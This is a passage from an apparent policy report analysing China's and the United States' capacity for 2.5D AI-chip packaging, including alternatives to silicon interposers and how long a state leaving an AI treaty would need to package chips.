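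SJ Semiconductor doesn't name any AI chip in describing its business, or give a yield or a capacity in wafers per month. According to its April 2026 listing announcement, its largest customer provided 41 percent of revenue in 2022, 73 percent in 2024 and 74 percent in the first half of 2025. That customer's purchases rose from about RMB 660 million in 2022 to about RMB 3.5 billion in 2024. The announcement doesn't identify the customer, but many outside observers assume it is Huawei, which designs the Ascend AI accelerators. The rapid growth is consistent with that assumption but doesn't confirm it.

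### An estimate of SJ Semiconductor's output

Revenue gives a rough idea of how many wafers SJ Semiconductor processes. Multi-chip packaging, the category that includes 2.5D work, brought in 53.66 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, or about RMB 1.83 billion. At 6.8 yuan to the dollar, that is about $45 million a month. TSMC charges roughly $10,000 on average for a CoWoS wafer. If SJ Semiconductor charged the same and all the revenue came from 2.5D packages, it would have processed

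$45 million ÷ $10,000 = 4,500 wafers a month

Both assumptions could be wrong. The category also includes chips stacked directly on top of each other, which the company makes in volume. If only half the revenue came from 2.5D work, output would be about 2,200 wafers a month. If the company charged half of TSMC's price, it would be about 9,000. A range of 2,000 to 9,000 wafers a month is a reasonable estimate, but it is not a company figure. The estimate also reflects what the company sold, so its installed capacity could be higher.

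In the middle of that range, SJ Semiconductor could package the earlier example's 12,000 H100s with about three days of output and 1.2 million with about nine months of output, assuming a 98 percent yield and enough logic dies and memory. Across the full range, 1.2 million would take between four and a half and 20 months. The company would also have to stop work for its existing customers, which a government could order it to do.

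SJ Semiconductor's multi-chip business has almost stopped growing. The company's total revenue rose by an average of 70 percent a year between 2022 and 2024, but it reports that multi-chip revenue was only 2.6 percent higher in the first half of 2026 than a year before. Revenue from its simpler work of bumping and testing wafers grew by 13.6 percent over the same period.

Lack of equipment is an unlikely explanation. The value of the company's unfinished construction and uninstalled machines fell by 36 percent during the half-year, mainly because it finished installing equipment and began using it. The company also reports a shortage of core materials for multi-chip packaging but doesn't name them. Customers may have had too few logic dies or too little HBM, or prices may have fallen while the number of wafers rose.

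The slow growth is some evidence against the view, in a Chinese securities report from March 2026, that packaging would set the upper limit on China's supply of computing power (quoted in Wilcox, 2026, *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*). If packaging machines had been the main limit, newly installed ones should have clearly raised sales. However, the machines may have gone to other parts of SJ Semiconductor's business, or may still have been going through qualification.

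SJ Semiconductor built this business under American restrictions. The US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in December 2020, so suppliers need a licence to sell it items covered by American export rules. The company still lists the loss of those licences as a risk to its production. Its growth after 2020 therefore shows that a Chinese firm can expand 2.5D packaging under partial controls, but not that it could do so under a complete embargo. SJ Semiconductor is testing Chinese grinding and sawing machines in trial production and has a project to replace imported materials in its silicon-interposer process.

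SJ Semiconductor gives another reason for China to invest in packaging. It argues that because Chinese fabs have trouble getting the equipment for the most advanced logic processes, joining several dies in one package is the most practical way for the country to make powerful processors with its own technology. If so, a Chinese accelerator needs more dies and more interposer area than a foreign one of equal performance, and the same number of wafers would provide less computing power.

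### JCET, Tongfu and Huatian

China's three largest packaging firms are much bigger than SJ Semiconductor, but there is less evidence that they make silicon-interposer packages. Liao's *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush* estimates 2026 revenue at 43.8 billion, apparently in yuan, for JCET and RMB 32.3 billion for Tongfu. SJ Semiconductor is on course for about RMB 7 billion. Most of the larger firms' revenue comes from ordinary packages for phones, cars, memory and computers.

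JCET's main process for joining several large dies, XDFOI, relies chiefly on fine copper wiring in polymer layers, so it is closer to CoWoS-R than to CoWoS-S. JCET announced in January 2023 that XDFOI had entered stable volume production, with packages of up to about 1,500 square millimetres, close to the area of a Hopper interposer. But the announcement concerned multi-chip packages in general, which need not contain HBM or a processor as large as the H100's.

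Tongfu told investors in March 2026 that it was "actively deploying" a technology it calls 2D+ and the packaging of chiplets, which are small dies designed to work together in one package, according to Wilcox. "Actively deploying" could mean anything from laboratory work to volume production. Liao reports a second phase of building at Huatian, worth about RMB 10 billion and intended partly to speed up volume production of 2.5D packages. Given that aim, Huatian probably had little or no such production when it planned the project.

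In its listing announcement, SJ Semiconductor describes all three, along with ASE and Amkor, as still expanding into multi-chip packaging. This is weak evidence that the three are behind, because ASE and Amkor already make 2.5D packages in volume and a company selling shares has an interest in making its rivals look less advanced. None of these statements about the three firms includes a capacity, a yield or the name of an AI chip, so a count of China's qualified output should include SJ Semiconductor and treat the other three as possible extra capacity.

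The larger firms could still contribute a lot after a withdrawal, because they have thousands of trained staff and many of the machines needed for the part of the work that OSATs do. If SJ Semiconductor could make more interposers than it could mount chips on, the government could send the surplus to JCET or Tongfu. Those firms would first have to qualify the work, which takes about six months when the machines are in place.

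### What Tongfu learned from AMD

Tongfu has packaged advanced processors for ten years for AMD, an American company that designs processors but no longer makes them. In April 2016, AMD sold Tongfu's affiliates an 85 percent stake in its packaging plants in Suzhou, near Shanghai, and Penang, in Malaysia. Wilcox, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, puts the price at about $371 million. A Chinese state investment fund provided roughly three-quarters of the money. AMD kept the other 15 percent and continued to send its chips to both plants.

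Tongfu also received a permanent, irrevocable and royalty-free licence to AMD's packaging technology. The licence would stay in force even if AMD sold the rest of its stake. Tongfu can use the technology for any customer, but only at the two plants. Wilcox found these terms in Tongfu's December 2016 filing to China's securities regulator, which is better evidence than a press report.

The plants have given Tongfu's engineers a lot of practice with difficult packages. AMD bought $1.5 billion of services from the plants in the first nine months of 2025, 25 percent more than a year earlier, and Wilcox writes that no other supplier could take over that volume for AMD's main processors. AMD's server processors contain many chiplets on one large organic substrate. To make them, a plant has to place expensive dies accurately, keep the substrate flat in the oven and test a finished package that draws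 hundreds of watts. Mounting finished 2.5D modules on their substrates takes the same skills.

AMD's plants provide much weaker evidence about interposers. Chiplets on an organic substrate don't need an interposer, because the substrate carries the signals between them. AMD's accelerators do need interposers, but AMD outsources that work. TSMC packages the MI300X, as Wilcox notes. For its first graphics processor with HBM, launched in 2015, AMD bought the interposers from UMC and had ASE assemble the package. AMD still owned the Suzhou and Penang plants at the time, so it didn't use them for this kind of product even before the sale.

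Wilcox argues that the licensed processes are a foundation for advanced packaging and that engineers must master them before they can package AI chips. That is true of mounting and testing, but the engineers would still need to learn to make interposers and to join chips to them through microbumps. They would learn little about either from working on AMD's processors.

Liao relays Chinese reports that the Penang plant has passed validation for packages containing several 3-nanometre chips, and that its bumping line has good yields. This shows that Tongfu can package dies from a current logic process well enough for a demanding customer. The reports don't mention an interposer. The plant is also in Malaysia, and if China withdrew from the treaty while Malaysia stayed in, China would probably lose access to it. China would keep the Suzhou plant and whatever its engineers had learned in Penang.

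Tongfu may also have a connection with Huawei. In the 2016 filing, Tongfu named HiSilicon, Huawei's chip design subsidiary, as an important customer in a passage about the former AMD plants. Huawei had not yet announced the Ascend line, so the filing can't show that Tongfu packages AI chips for Huawei. Investors have since asked Tongfu whether the Penang plant packages Ascend chips, and the company has declined to answer. Wilcox found no later filing that documents Tongfu using AMD's technology for other customers.

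The licence terms matter more for export controls than for breakout time. A government that left a treaty to build AI chips would be very unlikely to let a patent licence stop it. The number of engineers who could run a 2.5D line would matter more, and AMD's old plants have trained people for only part of that job.

### The building plans of 2026

Chinese packaging firms announced an unusually large number of projects between May and July 2026. TrendForce's *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion* (2026) counts nearly ten, worth almost RMB 40 billion in total. The eight it describes add up to RMB 36.1 billion, or about $5.3 billion.

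| Company and site | RMB billion | Planned work | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehope, Ningbo | 10.3 | bumping, 2.5D, flip-chip and wire-bond packages | eight years of construction |
| JCET, Shanghai | 7.8 | dense wiring layers, fine bumping, large multi-chip packages | first phase in second half of 2028 |
| Union Semiconductor subsidiary, Shanghai | at least 7.5 | fine-pitch bonding, dense wiring layers, large multi-chip packages | not given |
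| HKC, Shaoxing | 4.0 | automotive and power chips | not given |
| Huatian, Nanjing | 3.0 | packages for memory and memory controllers | not given |
| Hotchip, Nanchong | 2.0 | wafer testing, bumping, packages on glass and film | not given |
| Biwin, Greater Bay Area | 1.0 | memory packages | not given |
| Mingtai, Chengdu | 0.5 | ordinary and flip-chip packages | complete in 2027 |

TrendForce groups only the top three projects under 2.5D, 3D and chiplet work. They total RMB 25.6 billion, about 71 percent of the amount for all eight. The amount meant for 2.5D packaging must be lower, because only one of the four kinds of production line Forehope plans is for 2.5D. If Forehope divided its money equally among the four, the 2.5D line would get about RMB 2.6 billion, and the three projects would provide at most RMB 18 billion for 2.5D packaging.

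Even that figure is a high estimate. Yicai's *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion* reports that JCET did not disclose the new plant's product mix or capacity. But TrendForce lists the plant's production lines and says they will serve AI servers and graphics processors, so it must have taken these details from another source or a later statement. The lines it lists would make dense wiring layers, which suggests polymer interposers or bridges more than silicon interposers with through-silicon vias.

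TrendForce's list omits two large projects that SJ Semiconductor began in the same months. On 12 May it broke ground on a RMB 9.8 billion plant in Jiangyin, which will add capacity in all three of the company's businesses, from bumping to multi-chip packages. On 29 June it began work on a RMB 10 billion plant in Shanghai's Lingang district for stacking chips vertically. These projects bring the announced total to about RMB 56 billion, but only part of the Jiangyin money is likely to pay for 2.5D lines.

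The company's labels also make it hard to tell what its share sale will fund. The sale raised RMB 4.78 billion after costs. TrendForce's *SJ Semiconductor Reportedly Wins IPO Nod as China Bets on Advanced Packaging* (2026) reports that SJ Semiconductor planned to spend roughly RMB 4 billion of the proceeds on a 3D packaging project. But the company uses "three-dimensional" for its whole SmartPoser range, including packages on flat interposers, so some of that money may go to 2.5D work. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) links the sale to Beijing's push for self-reliance under American restrictions, which suggests the company would have little trouble raising more.

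Liao describes Huatian's RMB 10 billion second phase as a step towards volume production of 2.5D packages, while TrendForce describes the company's RMB 3 billion expansion in Nanjing, also part of a second phase, as a project for memory packages. These may be parts of one investment, so adding them together could count the same money twice.

Tongfu's plan is the least relevant to 2.5D packaging. TrendForce's *China's OSATs Step Up* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Tongfu announced it would raise RMB 4.4 billion for four projects, in memory, automotive chips, wafer-level packaging, and computing and communications. Jiemian, a Chinese news outlet cited by TrendForce, found that the projects would mainly expand Tongfu's existing processes. None is specifically for 2.5D packaging, and it is unknown how much of the plan might support it. Each project may take three years to build, so output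 might not arrive until early 2029 even if construction started immediately.

SJ Semiconductor's past spending gives a very rough idea of what the new money might buy. The company spent RMB 12.3 billion on buildings, equipment and other long-term assets from 2022 to mid-2025. If half of that went into multi-chip packaging and supports 4,500 wafers a month, each wafer of monthly output cost about RMB 1.4 million. At that rate, RMB 18 billion would add about 13,000 wafers a month. That would roughly quadruple China's known output, but the addition equals only a tenth of TSMC's expected capacity at the end of 2026. The true figure could be several times higher or lower, because the half share is a guess and SJ Semiconductor's lines may not have been full.

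Little of this capacity would arrive before the second half of 2028. JCET's first phase is due 24 to 30 months after its announcement in June 2026, which is similar to or slightly longer than the 20 to 25 months TSMC needed at Chiayi. The other companies have given longer schedules or none. Commercial caution probably explains some of the difference. Yicai reports that JCET will time its second phase to demand, and Forehope has spread its construction over eight years. A government that guaranteed orders could speed up both JCET's second phase and Forehope's construction.

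After a plant is built, its production lines still have to be made to work. JCET's factory for car chips in Shanghai passed its production-line qualification at the end of December 2025 and began operations in March 2026. Car chips have strict reliability tests, but their packages are much simpler than an AI accelerator's, so a 2.5D plant would probably take longer to get from qualification to useful volume.

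If the withdrawal happened in 2026 or 2027, the new projects would mostly still be building sites and equipment orders. By 2029, they could include several finished clean rooms with trained staff. The date of withdrawal therefore matters almost as much as the amount of investment Chinese firms have announced.

### How far is China behind?

Commentators often put China only a few years behind in packaging. SJ Semiconductor goes further, claiming no generational gap with the world's leaders in packages that use silicon interposers. *核心新股周巡礼系列 9* (陈 and 李, 2025) calls it a world-class packaging firm, but this is a brokerage digest of the company's own prospectus, so it adds little independent support.

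The size of the gap between SJ Semiconductor and TSMC depends on the measure, as the next table shows. The table dates TSMC's three-reticle interposer from a conference paper by TSMC engineers and uses the estimate above for SJ Semiconductor's output.

| Measure | TSMC | SJ Semiconductor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First volume production on silicon interposers | 2012 | 2024 or earlier | up to 12 years |
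| Silicon interposer of about 3 reticles shown | 2021 | May 2024 | about 3 years |
| Polymer interposer in volume | 2023 | trial production in mid-2026 | about 3 years and growing |
| Silicon bridges in volume | 2024 | verified by mid-2026 | about 2 years and growing |
| Package of 5.5 to 6 reticles | mass production in 2026 | process developed in first half of 2026 | unknown |
| Wafers per month | about 11,000 in 2022, 130,000 at end of 2026 | 2,000 to 9,000 in first half of 2026 | more than 4 years |

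The claim of a few years' gap is reasonable for interposer size. SJ Semiconductor's limit of three reticles is close to the 3.3 that TSMC gives for CoWoS-S. SJ Semiconductor also reports volume production of microbumps 20 micrometres apart, while TSMC's engineers gave 30 to 60 micrometres for CoWoS in 2023. Bump spacing alone doesn't prove much, though, because making fine bumps is easier than joining two large dies through them.

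SJ Semiconductor's claim to be level with the leaders also covers only silicon interposers, which TSMC no longer uses for Nvidia's newest processors. SJ Semiconductor had developed a six-reticle process using bridges by June 2026, but TSMC was already mass-producing 5.5-reticle packages with bridges and reporting yields above 98 percent. The available dates don't show whether SJ Semiconductor would need several years to get from a verified process to high yields or would learn quickly from its experience with silicon interposers.

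The gap in output is much larger. TSMC's capacity at the end of 2026 will be about 14 to 65 times SJ Semiconductor's estimated output. TSMC had more capacity in 2022 than SJ Semiconductor probably had in 2026. TSMC's capacity has been growing by about 80 percent a year, while SJ Semiconductor's multi-chip revenue hardly grew. By this measure, China was falling further behind in 2026, unless JCET or another firm has large 2.5D lines that it has not described.

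Yield is the most important measure that outsiders can't check. Liao lists yield control among China's remaining weaknesses, along with interposer capacity, HBM integration, substrates and cooling, but gives no figures. All the technical entries for SJ Semiconductor come from the company itself. An independent teardown of one of its packages would confirm the interposer's size and construction, but it would not show how many packages the company discards for each good one.

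If China withdrew, SJ Semiconductor's existing process and output would be enough to package 12,000 H100-size chips, even if its yield were poor. For tens of millions of chips, China's gap with TSMC in packaging volume would matter far more than its lag of a few years in interposer size.

### The United States

The United States can make advanced logic dies but has no CoWoS line to package them. TecnoAndroid reports that TSMC flies the wafers from its Arizona fabs to Taiwan because all its packaging capacity is there. If other treaty members cut that route after an American withdrawal, new dies designed for CoWoS would have to be stored.

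Intel is the main source of domestic US capacity. Its EMIB process connects dies through small silicon bridges inside the package substrate and needs no interposer. Intel has already shipped processors that combine EMIB with HBM, including its Ponte Vecchio data-centre chip, so it has qualified output. Taiwanese analysts cited by TecnoAndroid estimate that capacity for EMIB-T, the newest version, will be equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028.

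In 2028 Intel would have about a sixth of TSMC's expected capacity. These forecasts are second-hand, leave out yield, and give only a company-wide total, although Intel has packaging plants in both New Mexico and Malaysia. If half the 2027 capacity were in the United States, Intel could still package 7,500 to 10,000 wafers a month there, at least twice the 3,400 needed for 1.2 million H100-size packages a year. But the chips would have to be designed for EMIB in advance, because a die designed for CoWoS can't simply move to an Intel line.

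Amkor and TSMC plan to close the gap with new plants in Arizona. Amkor announced in October 2025 that it would finish the first building of its new campus in mid-2027 and begin production in early 2028. TSMC announced in March 2025 that it would build two packaging plants there. According to TecnoAndroid, Arizona and the AP7 campus in Taiwan will account for most of the increase in TSMC's CoWoS capacity by the end of 2028, but it doesn't give Arizona's share.

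If GlobalFoundries also keeps to its schedule, the United States could have a complete supply chain for silicon-interposer packages during 2028, with interposers from New York and assembly in Arizona. All of this is announced investment, and the interposers and part of the assembly depend on TSMC's designs and engineers. If the United States left a treaty in 2026 or 2027, it would have to rely on Intel for new AI chips or finish the Arizona plants early.

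Intel's lines would also give the United States more packaging capacity than China has shown, if the 2027 estimates are right and at least half the lines are in the country. China's advantage is that SJ Semiconductor already makes silicon-interposer packages in volume in China, so Chinese chip designers can keep using that kind of package.

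## Can useful AI chips be made without a silicon interposer?

Several companies already sell AI accelerators without a full silicon interposer. Some use polymer wiring, some put small pieces of silicon only where the wiring is densest, and some do without HBM. The main 2025 accelerator from Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, apparently has two small interposers instead of one large one, and about half of Huawei's estimated 2026 output probably has no HBM. These chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so a state that relied on them would need more chips, and therefore more logic wafers, electricity and network equipment.

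### Polymer interposers and fan-out wiring

A substitute for a silicon interposer has to reach the wiring density that HBM needs. TechSearch International (2021), Vardaman's consultancy, said this requires bumps 40 to 55 micrometres apart and lines about 2 micrometres wide. The wiring on ordinary package substrates is much coarser, so standard HBM needs some finer layer beneath it.

Polymer interposers can connect a processor to its memory, at least for older memory. The research processor Occamy connects to HBM2E, the generation before the H100's memory, through a silicon interposer whose wires are 4.1 micrometres apart from centre to centre, according to *Development of an Energy-Efficient and Real-Time Data Movement Strategy* (2026). A polymer interposer with 2-micrometre lines and gaps has almost the same spacing, 4 micrometres, which gives 250 wires per millimetre in each layer, though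 newer memory needs more layers.

Marvell, an American chip designer, reduces the number of wires by replacing the bottom chip in the memory stack. Ahmad and colleagues report that the new chip would send 4.1 terabytes a second over 1,024 fast connections, through a polymer interposer with 2-micrometre lines. That is more than an H100's five stacks supply together. But the result comes from a signal analysis, and the replacement chip needs an advanced logic process of its own.

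A plant that uses polymer interposers does not need deep etchers, via plating or fine silicon wiring, but it still needs accurate bonders and moulding equipment. Some fan-out processes avoid a separate interposer by building the wiring directly on chips already set in resin, but a fault in the wiring can then waste the chips.

Packages of this kind can be large. TSMC built one for its CoWoS-R cooling experiment that measures 3.3 reticles and has four processor dies and eight HBM stacks. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Advanced Packaging (Chiplet) Analysis* found CoWoS-R in a desktop AI processor now on sale, where it joins two dies at up to about 600 gigabytes a second. The GB10 has no HBM, so Amazon's Trainium2 is better evidence that polymer interposers work for data-centre accelerators.

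The saving in tools is now a better argument for polymer than speed is. *Heterogeneous Integration Using Organic Interposer Technology* (2020), a paper from Amkor, put the limit for signals on a silicon interposer at about 4 gigahertz, but Samsung has since designed one for 12 gigabits a second per wire, equivalent to about 6 gigahertz.

### Silicon bridges

Bridges use much less silicon per package than a full interposer. Intel is testing a 3 by 18 mm bridge between two reticle-size dies, according to Ahmad and colleagues. A 300 mm wafer holds about 1,200 bridges of that size. If an H100-size package needed six, one wafer would supply about 200 packages, compared with about 30 if each used a full interposer.

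Intel already ships server processors that use bridges with bumps 45 micrometres apart, in packages measuring 70 by 105 mm. AMD's MI250X, the accelerator in the Frontier supercomputer, attaches its HBM through bridges in a moulded layer. EMIB-T, Intel's newer version, has worked in tests with bumps about 36 micrometres apart. In Intel's simulations, it carried 12 gigabits a second per wire to HBM4E, or about 3.1 terabytes a second for a stack with 2,048 data wires. Ahmad and colleagues expect Google to use EMIB-T in a future AI chip. Intel has also shown a test package 240 mm square, but the sample on display was badly warped.

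EMIB-T, the newer version, needs some tools that the original EMIB does not, because it has through-silicon vias that carry power straight up through the bridge. Intel says this reduces voltage loss by 68 to 80 percent. The original has no such vias, so a state that copied it could do without deep etchers in its packaging plant. Chip Scale Review (2023) describes an assembly method that would suit an OSAT. The plant bonds a bridge to two chips with heat and pressure, places them on a substrate with a cavity for the bridge, and finishes with ordinary flip-chip soldering.

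Leading companies are adopting bridges mainly to build larger packages. AMD, for example, is moving its MI455X from a full silicon interposer to the bridge-based CoWoS-L, according to ServeTheHome. A state that wanted small packages would benefit less from the ability to build larger ones, but it would still save interposer wafers.

Putting bridges inside the substrate makes the substrate harder to produce. According to an undated column from the trade publisher I-Connect007, only six to eight companies make organic chip substrates, all in Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Malaysia. That count is probably out of date, since Chinese firms now make them too. A state with no experienced substrate maker could still run short of substrates after reducing its need for interposers.

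### Huawei's Ascend 910C

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, is an example of linking two processors through the substrate. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), Huawei's own paper, describes two identical dies in one package with eight memory stacks, but not the layer beneath them. BestHub's *Inside Huawei’s Ascend 910C AI Chip* relays an analysis by Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI computing power, which puts each die on its own silicon interposer and joins the halves through an organic substrate. The evidence for this central detail is therefore second-hand. TechInsights (2025) has examined the chip but released its findings only to subscribers.

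*StrataCL* (2026) gives a maximum bandwidth of 540 gigabytes a second between the 910C's two dies. Nvidia advertises 10 terabytes a second between the two dies of a Blackwell processor, about 19 times as much, which is within Heim's estimate of 10 to 20. Each 910C die reads its own HBM at 1.6 terabytes a second, so it can fetch data from the other half at most about a third as fast. Programmers can reduce the loss by treating the dies as separate processors. *Ascend to Science* (2026), for example, describes a four-chip computer as having eight processors.

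A newer design could lose much less. *CLIPGen* (2026) cites a link presented at a chip conference that year, which carries 1.24 terabits a second per millimetre of die edge across 30 mm of standard package. At that density, 540 gigabytes a second would need about 3.5 mm of edge, and a 26 mm edge could carry 4 terabytes a second. But standard HBM has no such link, so the memory still needs an interposer or bridges.

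Splitting the package mainly made each interposer smaller. Epoch AI estimates that a 910C die covers about 665 square millimetres. With four memory stacks, each 11 mm by 11 mm, the chips on each half cover about 1,150 square millimetres, or 1.3 reticles, compared with 2.7 for the whole package. SJ Semiconductor was still preparing its silicon-interposer process for volume production at up to two reticles in 2026, so the halves would suit that process much better than a single large interposer.

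However, the total interposer area doesn't fall. The chips in a 910C cover about 2,300 square millimetres, compared with 1,540 in an H100-size package. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the 910C a peak of 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, about 79 percent of the H100's. For the same peak performance, the 910C therefore needs about 1.9 times as much interposer area. It also needs twice as many memory stacks, of an older type.

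### Accelerators without HBM

Huawei made a bigger change in 2026 with the Ascend 950, which comes in two versions with the same processor die. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory that supplies 1.6 terabytes a second, and the 950DT has 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes a second. In the speech *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025) called both memories HBM and described the 950PR's as a low-cost kind. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR probably uses something closer to LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops, because a purported photograph shows the modules too far from the processor for HBM.

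No public teardown settles the question, but the 950PR's bandwidth doesn't require HBM. Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 reaches the same 1.6 terabytes a second with GDDR7, a graphics memory soldered to the circuit board around an ordinary package. The design study *Trillion-Parameter MoE in a Box* (2026) calculates that LPDDR would come close, with eight removable modules supplying 1.1 to 1.2 terabytes a second.

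The two versions of the Ascend 950 have the same peak arithmetic speed, 10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so comparing them shows the effect of slower memory. The language model in the earlier example has 70 billion parameters of one byte each. The chip does about two operations per parameter to process each token, a short fragment of text. It can process all the tokens in a prompt together, so it reads each parameter once and uses it thousands of times. When it writes an answer for one user, it has to read all 70 gigabytes again for every token.

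| Task | 950PR, 1.6 TB/s | 950DT, 4 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic for a 4,000-token prompt | 560 ms | 560 ms |
| Reading the model once for that prompt | 44 ms | 17.5 ms |
| Arithmetic for one token of the answer | 0.14 ms | 0.14 ms |
| Reading the model for one token of the answer | 44 ms | 17.5 ms |

These are minimum times, assuming the chip runs at full speed. Both versions take about 560 milliseconds to process the prompt because the chip can read memory and calculate at the same time, so the cheaper memory adds almost no delay. The 950PR then writes the answer at about 23 tokens a second, 2.5 times slower than the other version. Many users would accept that speed, but the operator would need more chips to serve the same number of people. Serving users in batches helps because each read of the model serves the whole batch, although the chip must also read separate data for each user's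 conversation.

The first stage of training, in which a model learns from existing text, resembles processing a prompt, so slower memory does limited harm. Slower memory matters more in reinforcement learning because the model has to write huge numbers of answers before it can learn from them. Suppose a 950DT spends 60 percent of its time writing and memory speed limits all of that work. On a 950PR, the same job would take 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.9 times as long, so finishing on time would require nearly twice as many chips. The chips in a large training run also have to share their results with each other, so extra chips add network traffic.

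GDDR and LPDDR can be adequate for prompt processing, although *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) calls them unsuitable for large-scale inference (the everyday running of trained models) and for leading models that rely on reinforcement learning. The 950PR's ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth is also close to an H100's. An H100 can do about 295 operations on 16-bit numbers for each byte it can read (*SGEMM-cube*, 2025), or about 590 on 8-bit numbers, compared with 625 for the 950PR. Two 950PRs come close to one H100 in both arithmetic and memory bandwidth, though the link between them would be slower than an H100's internal wiring.

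Some designs keep the whole model in memory on the processor dies. This memory is extremely fast but takes up a lot of silicon. A first-generation chip from Groq, an American company, holds 230 megabytes, so the 70-gigabyte model would need more than 300 chips, or over four logic wafers at about 70 chips per wafer. With that many chips, the links between them become important. *Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (2019) reports that with 16 of the British company Graphcore's processors connected, each core's average bandwidth was a quarter of its level with two. Nvidia has made a deal with Groq, which TechInsights links to faster answer-writing. The approach therefore has commercial value, but it would be one of the worst choices for a state short of logic wafers.

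### More chips of lower quality

A withdrawing state might accept inefficient chips if it had enough of them. Huawei already sells systems on this principle. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) compares Huawei's system of 384 Ascend 910C chips with Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell processors. Huawei's system has five times as many chips and almost twice the computing power, but it draws 4.1 times the electricity. It also needs 6,912 optical transceivers (18 per chip) to send data through glass fibre, and four of its 16 racks hold only network switches.

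Customers buy these systems. Xu said Huawei had deployed more than 300 by September 2025, which would be about 115,000 chips if all were full size. There is weaker evidence that the chips work well for training. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, couldn't complete a training run on Ascend chips even with help from Huawei's engineers. Huawei's software was less mature than Nvidia's, so better packaging alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

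The next table estimates what a state would need if it replaced H100s with twice as many chips like the 950PR. It assumes that each chip has two dies of 400 square millimetres (Epoch AI's estimate for the 950) and uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. It also assumes that a wafer holds about 140 such dies, half of which work, and that each chip needs as many transceivers as a chip in the 384-chip system. The last row shows the CoWoS-class packaging that the state would avoid if the new chips needed no interposer.

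| Input | To replace 12,000 H100s | To replace 1.2 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 24,000 | 2.4 million |
| Logic wafers | about 690 | about 69,000 |
| Electricity | 36 megawatts | 3.6 gigawatts |
| Optical transceivers | about 430,000 | about 43 million |
| Interposer wafers avoided | about 410 | about 41,000 |

At the same 50 percent yield, H100-size dies would take about 40,000 logic wafers for the larger programme. Avoiding the interposer would therefore use about 29,000 more logic wafers and save 41,000 interposer wafers. This is worthwhile if the state has logic wafers to spare and few packaging lines. It might be worthwhile for China, since the total of 69,000 logic wafers over a year is about a tenth of the advanced capacity that Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast for SMIC in 2026. A state with a single small logic fab would find the extra wafers much harder to supply.

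Power would matter little for the smaller programme. The larger one would need the output of several big power stations, which China could supply more easily than most countries. Patel, Nishball and Xie write that since 2011 China has added as much generating capacity as the entire American grid contains.

Networking may be another drawback, though this is less certain. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in one system and use a fifth of the system's cabinets for communications. Epoch AI notes that distant chips in such a system share narrower links, and that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge its performance. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues believe that TSMC makes Huawei's network switch chips through shell companies. If they are right, an embargo that cut off those chips could delay a large cluster even after its accelerators were ready.

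### Which substitutes get round the limit

| Substitute | Effect on the packaging limit | Input likely to run short next |
|---|---|---|
| Two small silicon interposers | loosens the limit on size but uses more interposer area | interposer wafers and HBM |
| Polymer interposer | loosens it by removing the need for a fab | accurate chip bonding and HBM |
| Silicon bridges | loosens it and moves part of the work to the substrate | substrates and HBM |
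| GDDR or LPDDR with one processor die | removes it | logic wafers and networking |
| On-chip memory | removes it | logic wafers |

The 950PR is hard to place in the table because it has two processor dies and Huawei hasn't said how it joins them. If an ordinary substrate connects them, the chip needs no CoWoS-class packaging. If they share an interposer, the interposer is still smaller by the area that HBM would have occupied.

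A state can use these substitutes quickly only if it designed its chips for them before it withdrew, because a new design would take longer than many of the factory conversions described earlier. China has an advantage here because, according to Xu, the same Ascend 950 die works with both of Huawei's memories. If one of them is close to LPDDR, the government could decide after withdrawal how many dies to package with each memory.

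## How long would a withdrawing state need, and would packaging hold it up?

Going by the cases in the earlier sections, a withdrawing state would need about six months to restart an idle CoWoS-class line, 21 months to convert a factory and 30 months to build a new plant. These are central estimates with wide ranges. China already has working lines, so a memory shortage would probably hold up its AI chips before packaging did.

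### What others have estimated

There appears to be no published estimate of how long a withdrawing state would need to start packaging AI chips. The decade or more that Scher and colleagues mention covers the whole supply chain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes secretly building a chip supply chain as "very difficult" but gives no duration. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a classification of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, argues that a fab for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to build secretly today. Both judgements are about secret construction, not about building openly after withdrawal.

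Records of fab construction are more useful. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its construction times from a study of 635 chip fabs built between 1990 and 2020. Those fabs took 1.6 to 2.2 years (19 to 26 months) to go from construction to production, depending on the region. TSMC needed a similar 20 to 25 months for its packaging plant at Chiayi. Because chip fabrication has many more steps than packaging, the similarity suggests that constructing the building takes up much of the time in both cases.

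The time needed to set up a packaging line can also be compared with the time needed to build a data centre. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how quickly a state could catch up after acquiring chips. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build, and the fastest planned site of about a gigawatt will take 12. A state can build its data centres and its packaging line at the same time, so a line that is ready in six months might cause no delay, while one that takes 21 months would leave the data centre empty for roughly nine to 17 months.

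### An estimate for three starting points

The durations below are this report's own estimates, in months, of the time from the day the state stops observing the limits to the first month of volume output. Each cell gives a low, central and high figure.

| Step | Idle qualified line | Converted factory | New building | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart machines, find staff and materials | 1 / 2 / 4 | none | none | assumptions |
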